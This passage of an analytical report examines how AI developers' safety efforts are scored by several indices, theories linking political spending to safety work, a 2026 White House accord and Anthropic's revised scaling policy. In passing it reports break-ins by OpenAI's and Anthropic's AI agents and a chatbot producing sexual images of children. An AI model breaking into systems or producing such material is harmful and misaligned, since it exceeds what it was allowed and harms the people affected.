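The gap is widest for internal oversight, which companies could improve without a scientific breakthrough. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

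These scores measure what companies have written down, which may not match what they do. Stelling and colleagues mainly checked whether commitments existed and did not judge how well each would work.

Asking companies whether they follow their safety frameworks is not enough to measure how much they do for safety, because a framework that requires less is easier to implement fully. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI said it was still implementing its own. But the institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework a C, below OpenAI's C+ and Anthropic's B-.

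Those reviewers also ranked Anthropic's framework first, but their ranking is only partly independent of the one by Stelling and colleagues. Stelling and colleagues, who include Siméon Campos of the non-profit SaferAI, based their criteria on an earlier proposal that Campos helped write. The institute took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its reviewers chose the grades themselves. If the SaferAI criteria omit something important, both rankings are likely to omit it too.

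### Checking whether companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had acted on their promises. They checked all 16 signatories of the White House commitments against 30 yes-or-no items, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the others.

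The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 76.7 per cent and Microsoft with 73.3 per cent. Meta scored 66.7 per cent and Apple came last with 13.3 per cent. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is one item out of 30, which means very little because the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of all scores.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17 per cent according to the paper's summary but 22.9 per cent according to its results section. The lower figure must be right if the rest of the paper is accurate. The three security items were worth 48 points across all 16 companies, and the five companies that scored above zero earned at most 10 points between them, or 20.8 per cent, because none got full marks.

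A zero here means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company protects its models. The company may still protect them, and may have good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade investment in protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. A developer could therefore spend heavily on preventing the theft of a dangerous model without improving its score in either exercise.

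This bias towards disclosure could distort a comparison with political spending. A developer with a large policy department has more people to lobby officials and may also have more to write transparency reports and answer surveys. Its political spending and its safety score could then rise together even if its engineers did nothing differently.

Disclosure can also draw criticism that a less candid company might avoid. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after many OpenAI staff were already using the model. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand.

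Some points in the study by Wang and colleagues required no effort. Four of the 30 items concern ways to identify AI-generated images and audio. The eight companies that made no models producing either got full marks on these items, which added 13 percentage points to their totals. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who considered harm as well as helpful steps, gave Meta a D- for current harms, and one of them called the company "notorious" on children's safety.

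The scores also partly reflect membership of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members were the six highest-scoring companies, averaging 74.4 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. One item gave a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and most companies that earned the point did so through Forum membership. The Forum also engages with governments, so a researcher who treated membership as political activity would count it in both the safety score and the political measure.

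Counting kept promises has two further problems. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments had changed what companies did. A company can also improve its record by promising less, since it can't break a pledge it has withdrawn. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

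The institute published the first edition of its AI Safety Index in November 2024. The Summer 2026 edition is the fourth and covers nine companies. Its seven reviewers considered 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment, meaning the tests that companies ran on their current models
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
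- governance and accountability
- information sharing and public messaging

Reviewers graded only the domains assigned to them. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.88 and 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral, a French developer, 0.33. OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the results table but a C+ in the accompanying text. The C is consistent with the other grades, which the institute seems to have rounded down.

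The index covers more than the other two exercises, including harm that has already happened, and the institute publishes the evidence that its reviewers saw. But individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. The gap of 0.38 between Anthropic and OpenAI is about one step on the grading scale, such as from a C+ to a B-. It could reflect broad agreement or one or two unusually strong opinions.

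Changes in rank also need careful interpretation. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in 2026, when it failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and not answering also left reviewers with less evidence on the others. Reviewers also had more serious reasons to mark xAI down, including reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a large scale.

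The institute also campaigns for limits on AI development. In 2023 it called on AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Endorsing that statement is another of the 37 indicators, so a company that tests its models thoroughly but opposes a ban can lose marks for its opinion. The effect seems small in practice, since Z.ai got a D for information sharing even though its chief executive signed the statement.

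Mistral's last place partly reflects a disagreement about which risks matter. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics". He argues that some large companies exaggerate these risks to win regulations that would protect them from smaller competitors. One of the index's indicators is how openly a company talks about catastrophic risk, so if he is right, the index rewards those companies for statements that serve their commercial interests. But Mistral also did badly on measures that don't depend on this argument, as it had no published safety framework and its models performed poorly on safety benchmarks.

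### An index that already counts politics

The 2026 edition keeps the lobbying indicator from the July 2025 edition and adds election money to the evidence for it. Reviewers saw entries on Anthropic's first $20 million gift to Public First Action and Greg Brockman's role in the super PAC Leading the Future. They mentioned OpenAI's connection to Leading the Future when they criticized the company's policy record.

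This makes the overall score unsuitable for testing whether political spending and safety go together. Suppose Northfold and a rival run identical tests and have equally good safeguards, but Northfold gives money to a group that supports AI regulation and the rival gives to a group that opposes it. Reviewers give Northfold a B+ for information sharing and public messaging and the rival a C+. That difference alone puts Northfold about 0.17 points ahead overall. If a researcher then found that companies funding pro-regulation groups have higher safety scores, the result would reflect only how the reviewers graded information sharing and public messaging.

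The size of the effect depends on how the reviewers weighed the evidence. The domain has ten indicators, so if they were weighted equally, policy engagement would make up one-sixtieth of the overall score, and moving from an F to an A on it would add less than 0.07 points. The real weight is probably greater, because the institute's description of every grade in this domain refers to a company's stance on regulation or oversight.

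A simple remedy is to leave out the whole domain and average the other five. The result is a range because the institute gives only letter grades for each domain. The calculation here assumes that the domain grades were also rounded down.

| Developer | Overall score | Information sharing | Score without information sharing | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | 2.45 to 2.53 | C+ |
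| OpenAI | 2.28 | B- | 2.14 to 2.20 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B- | 1.81 to 1.87 | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.24 to 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 0.52 to 0.58 | D- |

The order stays the same, so lobbying and public messaging don't explain the ranking of these five companies. The remedy is incomplete, though, because the institute showed every reviewer the evidence for all six domains, and an opinion about a company's politics could have affected other grades. Policy proposals also count elsewhere in the index. Under existential safety, for example, the institute lists OpenAI's call for new governance institutions among the industry's constructive attempts.

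The risk assessment domain is a better measure of safety effort because the institute counts only assessments that companies have carried out, not promises, though the grades still depend on what companies disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ in this domain, so there is very little difference between them that political spending could explain.

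## Why political spending and safety effort might be linked

Four explanations could link what an AI developer spends on politics with what it does for safety.

- **Substitution:** a company uses voluntary promises and lobbying to avoid a binding law, then cuts its safety effort once the danger of a law has passed.
- **Sincere complement:** a company that pays for safety because it cares about it lobbies for laws that make its rivals pay too.
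- **Commercial complement:** a company that already pays for safety lobbies for those same laws because they would cost its rivals more than they cost it.
- **Common cause:** growth, accidents and public attention raise political spending and safety effort together, without either affecting the other.

Several of these explanations can apply to one company at once. Each can also lead lobbying and safety budgets to rise together for years, and they differ only in what happens when circumstances change.

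### Substitution

The theory behind substitution comes from research on pollution. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that people who want a law have to put resources into organising and campaigning for it. If companies restrain themselves enough, a law would add too little to be worth that effort. Self-restraint therefore deters political action by leaving the public better off, unlike the usual ways of keeping competitors out of a market, which make entry less rewarding.

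A hypothetical example shows how lobbying can reduce voluntary safety effort. Suppose a safety law would be worth $100 million to the public, and campaigning for it would cost $30 million. If the industry voluntarily adopts measures worth $70 million, the law would add only $30 million in benefit, so a campaign would no longer be worthwhile. If each dollar of public benefit costs the industry 50 cents, those measures cost it $35 million. Now suppose the industry spends $5 million on lobbying, which makes the law harder to pass and doubles the cost of a campaign to $60 million. Voluntary measures worth $40 million are then enough to prevent a campaign, and they cost the industry $20 million. Including the lobbying, the industry saves $10 million by doing less for safety.

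The public does not always lose from such a bargain. The working-paper version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, even after counting the costs of influencing policy. Without lobbying, the public in the invented example gets $70 million with or without the bargain, because a $100 million law would have cost it $30 million to win. Lobbying reduces the public's gain to $40 million.

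Substitution can explain what AI developers do only if three things are true. Developers must expect a binding law to cost them more than their promises do. Legislators or voters must accept promises as a partial replacement for law. And keeping the promises must cost money that the companies wouldn't otherwise spend. If all three are true, safety effort should rise when a strict law looks likely and fall when it no longer does, even if revenue keeps growing.

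Maxwell and colleagues found evidence for part of this. Companies released less toxic waste when the threat of regulation grew. The researchers used membership of conservation groups as a measure of that threat, which is imperfect because members may also put pressure on companies as customers or neighbours. The comparison with AI is weaker still because outsiders can measure toxic waste but have no similar measure of safety effort, so an AI developer might be able to satisfy the public with a promise alone.

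*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how this could work with tests of AI models. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary "if-then" commitments, such as those in their safety frameworks, but also describe the science of testing as too young for detailed law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of SB 1047 that this immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the tests look more rigorous, which strengthens the case for relying on voluntary commitments.

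Both claims can be true, since a test can be good enough to guide a company's decisions but too crude to write into law. Yew and Judge make a conceptual argument without counts, and they don't claim that the techniques fail to protect people. A test that finds a dangerous capability is useful even if the company paid for it to avoid legislation. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites research finding that social media platforms similarly moderated content partly to avoid regulation.

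The record since 2023 does not fit substitution well, because voluntary promises have also become the basis for laws, as safety frameworks did in California's SB 53. But SB 53 is much less strict than SB 1047, so the promises may have helped replace a strict bill with a mild law. Companies may also keep up their safety effort without any threat of law if it pays for itself. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* mentions the theory that pollution is a symptom of inefficient production, so companies save money by cleaning up. The equivalent for AI is that customers will pay more for a model that reliably does what they ask.

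### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company undertook to:

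- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from breaking into other systems
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the process and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord's signatories argue that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely, and that the steps they agreed to will give the public confidence in the technology. They promise to take these steps whether or not the law requires it, and add that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards.

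A reasonable case for starting this way is that companies can begin audits without waiting for Congress, and legislators could later learn from what worked. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

One would expect the same features if the companies wanted to avoid a law. The accord contains no penalties, and its phrase "over time" sets no deadline. The companies signed it 20 days after OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before December, so a legislator reluctant to act could now point to a voluntary alternative.

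But OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and Anthropic had endorsed several state safety laws. It would be odd for either company to sign mainly to prevent the kind of law it was publicly requesting, unless it expected the request to fail. That motive is easier to attribute to Google and Meta, given their record on such laws. Still, their signatures are weak evidence of it, because refusing a president's invitation has its own downsides.

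Substitution also doesn't easily explain why any single company would make commitments to prevent a law that would apply to all of them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. If the accord prevents a law, Microsoft will benefit too, without having promised any audits. A joint agreement reduces the temptation to leave such commitments to others but does not remove it.

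The best place to look for new effort is internal audit teams, because several signatories already used outside testers, while internal audit was a common gap in the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. If the substitution explanation is right, companies will build these teams while Congress might act and let them shrink once that threat has passed. It is too early to test this. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering giving the accord legal force, so the threat remains, and a company that hires auditors now could have any of the motives described here.

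### Sincere complement

A company that is sincere about safety believes that an unsafe model could do great harm, whoever builds it. Careful testing costs money and delays releases, so a company that tests more than its rivals risks losing customers to them. Its caution can't prevent a rival from causing a disaster. Only a law can restrain unwilling rivals, so the company spends money on both safety and politics to prevent that harm.

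Such a company should support rules stricter than its own current practice, as long as they also apply to its rivals, and it should keep asking for them after a bill fails.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical game to show why companies might benefit from a law that restricts them. In the game, one company develops a general-purpose model, another adapts it for a particular use, and a regulator sets minimum safety standards. Suitable standards for both companies act as a commitment that makes the final model safer and better performing than it would be without regulation. The two companies are partners in a supply chain, so the finding applies to competing developers only by analogy.

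In the same game, weak standards that apply only to the company adapting the model can make the technology less safe. Developers have often asked for rules of that kind. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and three described companies pushing for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on general-purpose models. A company that lobbies for a safety law can therefore make AI less safe, even when it means well.

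The experts disagreed about how sincere the companies were. A policy analyst thought that some really wanted to put public health and safety first. A think tank leader agreed that some support for regulation was genuine, but warned that more self-interested companies could co-opt it.

The main weakness of this explanation is that it fits almost any behavior. A rise in a company's safety effort can be read as sincerity, and a fall after a bill fails can be read as a response to competition. Several developers, for example, have weakened pledges to pause development. A sincere company might do this because its rivals remained free to continue, but so might a company that had used its pledge to avert a law, because the law no longer looked likely.

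Opposing an affordable rule that would bind every company equally should count against the sincerity of a developer's safety commitments. Anthropic's objection to SB 1047 penalties that could apply before any harm occurred is only a partial example, because the company also doubted that testing methods were mature enough.

### Commercial complement

Even a company that doesn't care about safety may want a safety law if it has already paid for safety measures, perhaps because its customers demanded them, and its rivals haven't. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs, a phrase associated with Steven Salop and David Scheffman. Innes and Sam (2008) list it among the possible motives for voluntary pollution cuts, along with deterring stricter rules, lawsuits, boycotts and inspections. Companies may therefore make the same cut either to prevent a stricter standard or to bring one about.

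Suppose Northfold, a fictional developer, spends $40 million a year on testing and its main rival spends nothing. A bill would require both to test at Northfold's level. Northfold would pay another $2 million for paperwork, while the rival would pay $40 million and release its models later. If Northfold gained $10 million in profit from the rival's delays and spent $3 million lobbying for the bill, its net gain would be $5 million.

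If legislators then added outside audits that cost Northfold $20 million, the company would be better off with no bill unless the audits also brought in more than $15 million of extra profit. A company with purely commercial motives should therefore support rules that match what it already does and resist rules that go much further. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them.

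In 1971 the economist George Stigler concluded that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained how such rules win public support. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' argument in public while also pleasing the bootleggers.

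Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" were separate groups, but an AI developer can contain both. Its safety researchers may want a law because they fear a catastrophe, while its finance department wants the same law because a rival would struggle to comply. The researchers may therefore be sincere even if the company would profit.

There are good reasons to doubt that profit explains much of the lobbying for AI safety laws. Only three of the 17 experts discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were sceptical. One said that AI companies had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, though that reason has weakened since early 2024. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Northfold's $40 million of testing would be 4 per cent of the cost of such a run. *A Framework for the Private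 Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, although they have often used existing rules to their advantage.

AI safety laws are also poorly designed for protecting large companies from new competitors. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts small start-ups, and Google and Meta, which have the most to lose from new competition, oppose such laws.

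A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. Among the largest developers, a testing requirement would delay a company with weak safety procedures more than one with strong ones. Anthropic could gain on xAI this way even if no law kept start-ups out.

Accusing a company of this motive can also be a lobbying tactic. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes industries that complain of regulatory capture in order to oppose regulation, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that do this. The head of Mistral says that larger rivals exaggerate extreme risks to win favourable rules. He may be right, but his company would also benefit if legislators believed him.

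### Common cause

A developer's political spending and safety spending can be closely correlated simply because both grow with its revenue, even if neither affects the other. For example, if a developer always spends 0.1 per cent of its revenue on lobbying and 5 per cent on safety, revenue growth from $1 billion to $4 billion would raise its lobbying budget from $1 million to $4 million and its safety budget from $50 million to $200 million.

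Events can also affect both safety work and lobbying. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the US government's reversal on safety reviews. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Secretary complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. Less than a year later, the administration assigned the renamed body to review AI models. By then the National Security Agency was using a powerful new model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, and the public had turned against data centres. A developer facing such reviews has reason to test its models more thoroughly and to talk to officials more often.

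The accord likewise came after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents. Such an incident can lead a company to strengthen its controls and hire lobbyists in the same month.

If shared causes such as company size and outside events fully explain the link between political spending and safety effort, the link should disappear among companies of similar size that faced the same events. In that case, developers that spend little on politics should also increase their safety work after a serious incident.

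Growth can explain how much a company lobbies, but not which policies it supports. Anthropic and Meta have both grown, yet they have taken opposite sides on most safety bills. The effects of public attention are also hard to distinguish from substitution, because an incident that draws attention also makes a strict law more likely. A company trying to avoid that law would increase both its safety work and its lobbying, but both would also increase if the incident had affected each separately. The two explanations would imply different behavior only later, if the threat of a law faded before the public lost interest.

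The table compares what each explanation would lead one to expect from a company after three possible events.

| Explanation | Congress rules out new AI laws | A bill demands more than the company now does | Revenue stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Safety effort falls soon afterwards | Offers promises instead | Effort lasts while a law still threatens |
| Sincere complement | Effort holds unless competition forces cuts | Supports it if rivals must comply too | Protects safety from cuts for as long as it can |
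| Commercial complement | Effort falls to what customers will pay for | Opposes it unless rivals lose much more | Keeps lobbying only if it pays |
| Common cause | Little change | No clear expectation | Both budgets stop growing |

### What studies of regulatory capture show

Researchers have studied how AI companies influence policy more closely than why they do it. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about which methods of influence mattered most in American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping what policymakers discuss and which solutions they consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, nine mentioned control of information, and four mentioned donations and gifts.

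Some of the answers support a link between voluntary commitments and politics. One expert said that commitments such as those made to the White House in 2023 "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues caution that this isn't always harmful and that self-regulation can be beneficial.

The interviewer showed the experts a list of methods and asked them to choose, so the fifteen mentions of agenda-setting and four of donations measure what came to mind as important. They don't show that agenda-setting is more common than donations or has nearly four times the effect. The sample was not random, and it excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviews also took place before AI companies' leaders and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections, and donations might well rank higher today.

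Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public interest, and their experts named 14 different goals for regulation. People who disagree about those goals will disagree about whether a particular law is a case of capture.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues used news articles instead of interviews. They listed 27 ways companies gain influence over regulation and looked for them in 100 articles. Twenty-five came from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories found by searching three periods between 2023 and 2025, chosen around AI summits and negotiations over the EU AI Act. They found 249 instances of these methods, and only 11 articles contained none.

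Those totals depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the forum and 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. Officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24 per cent of the forum articles and 5 per cent of the Reuters stories. Both sets covered much the same industry and period, so lobbying can't have been that much more common in the events behind one set than in those behind the other. The people who shared articles in the forum were interested in capture and probably picked stories about it.

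The methods were also hard to identify. Two people read each article separately and at first recorded exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35 articles, they agreed on none. They settled their differences by discussion, which made the labelling more careful, but another team might still choose different labels.

Even if every label were correct, the count would include only the influence that journalists report. A company that over lunch persuades an aide to drop a clause may never appear in a news story, while one public campaign may appear in dozens. A count of articles also can't show whether a law would have been different without the lobbying. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They repeat in the University of Edinburgh's summary of the research, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and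 oversight*, that they can't draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

One of the 27 methods is "ethics washing", or posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action. A reader can identify both ethics washing and lobbying in an article, but can't tell whether the company would have done more testing had it lobbied less. Neither the interviews nor the article counts measure safety effort inside the companies, so they can't show whether that effort rises or falls with political spending.

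### Two companies with the same record

Suppose Northfold has an equally large competitor, Southmere. Each spends $4 million a year on lobbying and has 80 people working on safety. Both have signed the accord, hired the same outside auditor and told Congress that a law may make sense over time. Their lobbying reports list the same bills. Any index built from public records would give them the same score.

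Northfold's directors want a law because they fear what an unsafe model could do, whoever builds it. Southmere's directors want to avoid a law and think they need the audits to do so. Interviews wouldn't reveal this difference in motive, because both boards would say they care about safety.

Then Congress passes a law that overrides state AI rules, adds no safety duties and makes clear that none will follow for ten years. Neither company's revenue changes, and no incident makes the news. Southmere now has no reason to pay for its audits. It lets the auditor's contract lapse and moves 50 of its 80 safety staff to product development. Northfold keeps its auditor and continues to lobby for a law that has little chance of passing.

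A year later Southmere is releasing models two months faster and taking Northfold's customers, so Northfold cuts its safety team as well. Someone who compared the companies only then would again find similar records. The order of events would still show how they differ, because Southmere made its cuts when the threat of a law disappeared, and Northfold did so only after it began losing business.

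## What changed at each company as its political spending grew

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Twelve days later the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Work on the new policy had begun a year before the gift, so the timing does not show that political spending led Anthropic to weaken its commitment. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pause pledges, although their positions on regulation differ sharply from Anthropic's.

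### Anthropic before the gift

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI developer, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards against misuse and theft, and matched them to what a model could do. If a model became too dangerous for the existing safeguards, Anthropic would pause until they were sufficient. The company had no lobbyists of its own at the time.

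The pledge always had an exception, which Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says originally covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said that in that case it would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government, so the old policy already paired weaker safeguards with more political activity.

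Before its political spending became large, Anthropic began to loosen its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* nonetheless presented the October 2024 version of the policy as keeping that commitment.

Anthropic's lobbying spending more than quadrupled in 2025. In May of that year, the company activated the ASL-3 safeguards under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which mainly aim to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Critics were already unhappy, and a forum post from that month is titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. But Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that blocking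 jailbreaks needed help from many departments with other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the policy.

SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had endorsed, allows the state to fine developers that violate their own frameworks, which gave Anthropic a reason to promise less. At the end of 2025, shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog called the Midas Project, describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher sees a company minimising its legal duties, though cautious lawyers might have recommended the same approach to a company that meant to keep every promise. In either case,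 the detailed promises stayed voluntary, which made them easier to withdraw.

### February 2026

| Date | Safety | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karnofsky starts pushing for a new policy | |
| Late 2025 | Anthropic publishes its compliance framework | Public First launches |
| 12 February 2026 | | Anthropic gives $20 million to Public First Action |
| 19 February | Anthropic sets a goal for its new safety roadmap | The group's Democratic arm is spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores |
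| 24 February | Anthropic drops the pause pledge | |
| 21 July | | Anthropic gives another $20 million |

The figure for Bores, the New York congressional candidate, comes from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's existing ASL-3 safeguards remain. The company had planned to protect model weights against theft by hostile states, but the policy now lists this as a recommendation to the industry. In place of the old pledge, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. According to Slashdot's summary of a TIME report, it will delay development only if it believes that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Chief executive Dario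 Amodei and the board approved the policy unanimously.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that the risk was high. The political climate had turned against regulation. Future models would also need some safeguards that a single company could not achieve alone. RAND, a think tank, had concluded that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

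Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, was more concerned about incentives inside the company. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, the old policy would require a slowdown that could badly damage the business and, in his view, do little for the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company's judgments were unreasonable. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the required safeguards ready by then without drastically slowing development, possibly for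 years.

If his dates are right, the gift cannot have prompted the revision, because Public First did not exist in February 2025. Anthropic is also unlikely to have written a new policy, a roadmap and its first Risk Reports in twelve days.

But the dates do not rule out substitution. Karnofsky started pushing for the change within five months of Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and a month after Donald Trump returned to the White House. If Anthropic had made its promises partly to head off a strict law, it would have wanted to relax them then. Karnofsky says that poor prospects for regulation did not prompt the revision, because they were already well known by 2026. That explains why they did not trigger the February 2026 announcement, but not whether they mattered when he started pushing for the change.

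Pressure from the Pentagon is another possible explanation for Anthropic dropping its pause pledge, but probably not the right one. In the week of the announcement, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei to roll back the company's safeguards or risk losing a $200 million contract. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) says it is unclear whether the two events were related. It cites a source who says Anthropic refused to give way on AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Dropping the pledge would not have settled a dispute over how the armed forces could use the models.

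### What the critics say

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep its promises, but that it broke commitments people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear".

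The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable", and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was binding. They disagree about how much a company should suffer for withdrawing a promise. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, while Habryka thinks a company should be accountable for a broken promise even when breaking it is the right decision.

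Habryka also argues that the pledge benefited Anthropic's employees by giving them "social license" to work there. If so, the pledge may have worked like the voluntary measures in the substitution theory, except that it reassured worried colleagues and critics rather than legislators. Anthropic could then drop it once it needed their approval less.

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, were negative about the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think that dropping the pledge openly and publishing more about its risks was the best of Anthropic's three choices. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and paused, they argue, less careful rivals could have moved ahead. If it had kept the pledge and used the exception, it would have been encouraged to understate how much risk it was adding.

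They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra transparency. They suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum level of staff or investment for the goals in its roadmap. Such a commitment would also have helped outsiders tell whether Anthropic's safety effort fell after February, which they currently cannot do.

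### Anthropic since February

One completed goal suggests that Anthropic's safety work continued. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company planned to build an internal system that could find as many jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and, by its own assessment, reported finishing on 6 October 2026.

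Government pressure also led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards and have more contact with officials. The export controls of June 2026 sent the company into urgent negotiations. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to a video published with *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

In July, when Anthropic announced its second gift to Public First Action, it called transparency alone "insufficient" and said governments should eventually have the legal power to slow or block dangerous releases by any developer. It had given up its own promise to pause five months earlier. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that Anthropic was doing less to win stronger regulation than its own reasoning required, and the July proposals partly answered that criticism.

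By October, Anthropic was privately promoting its own bill to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people, according to Politico, as cited in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026). Lansing thinks this shows that Anthropic doesn't want to lose control of regulation. The test would also be hard to meet before a release, because officials would have to show that deaths were imminent rather than possible.

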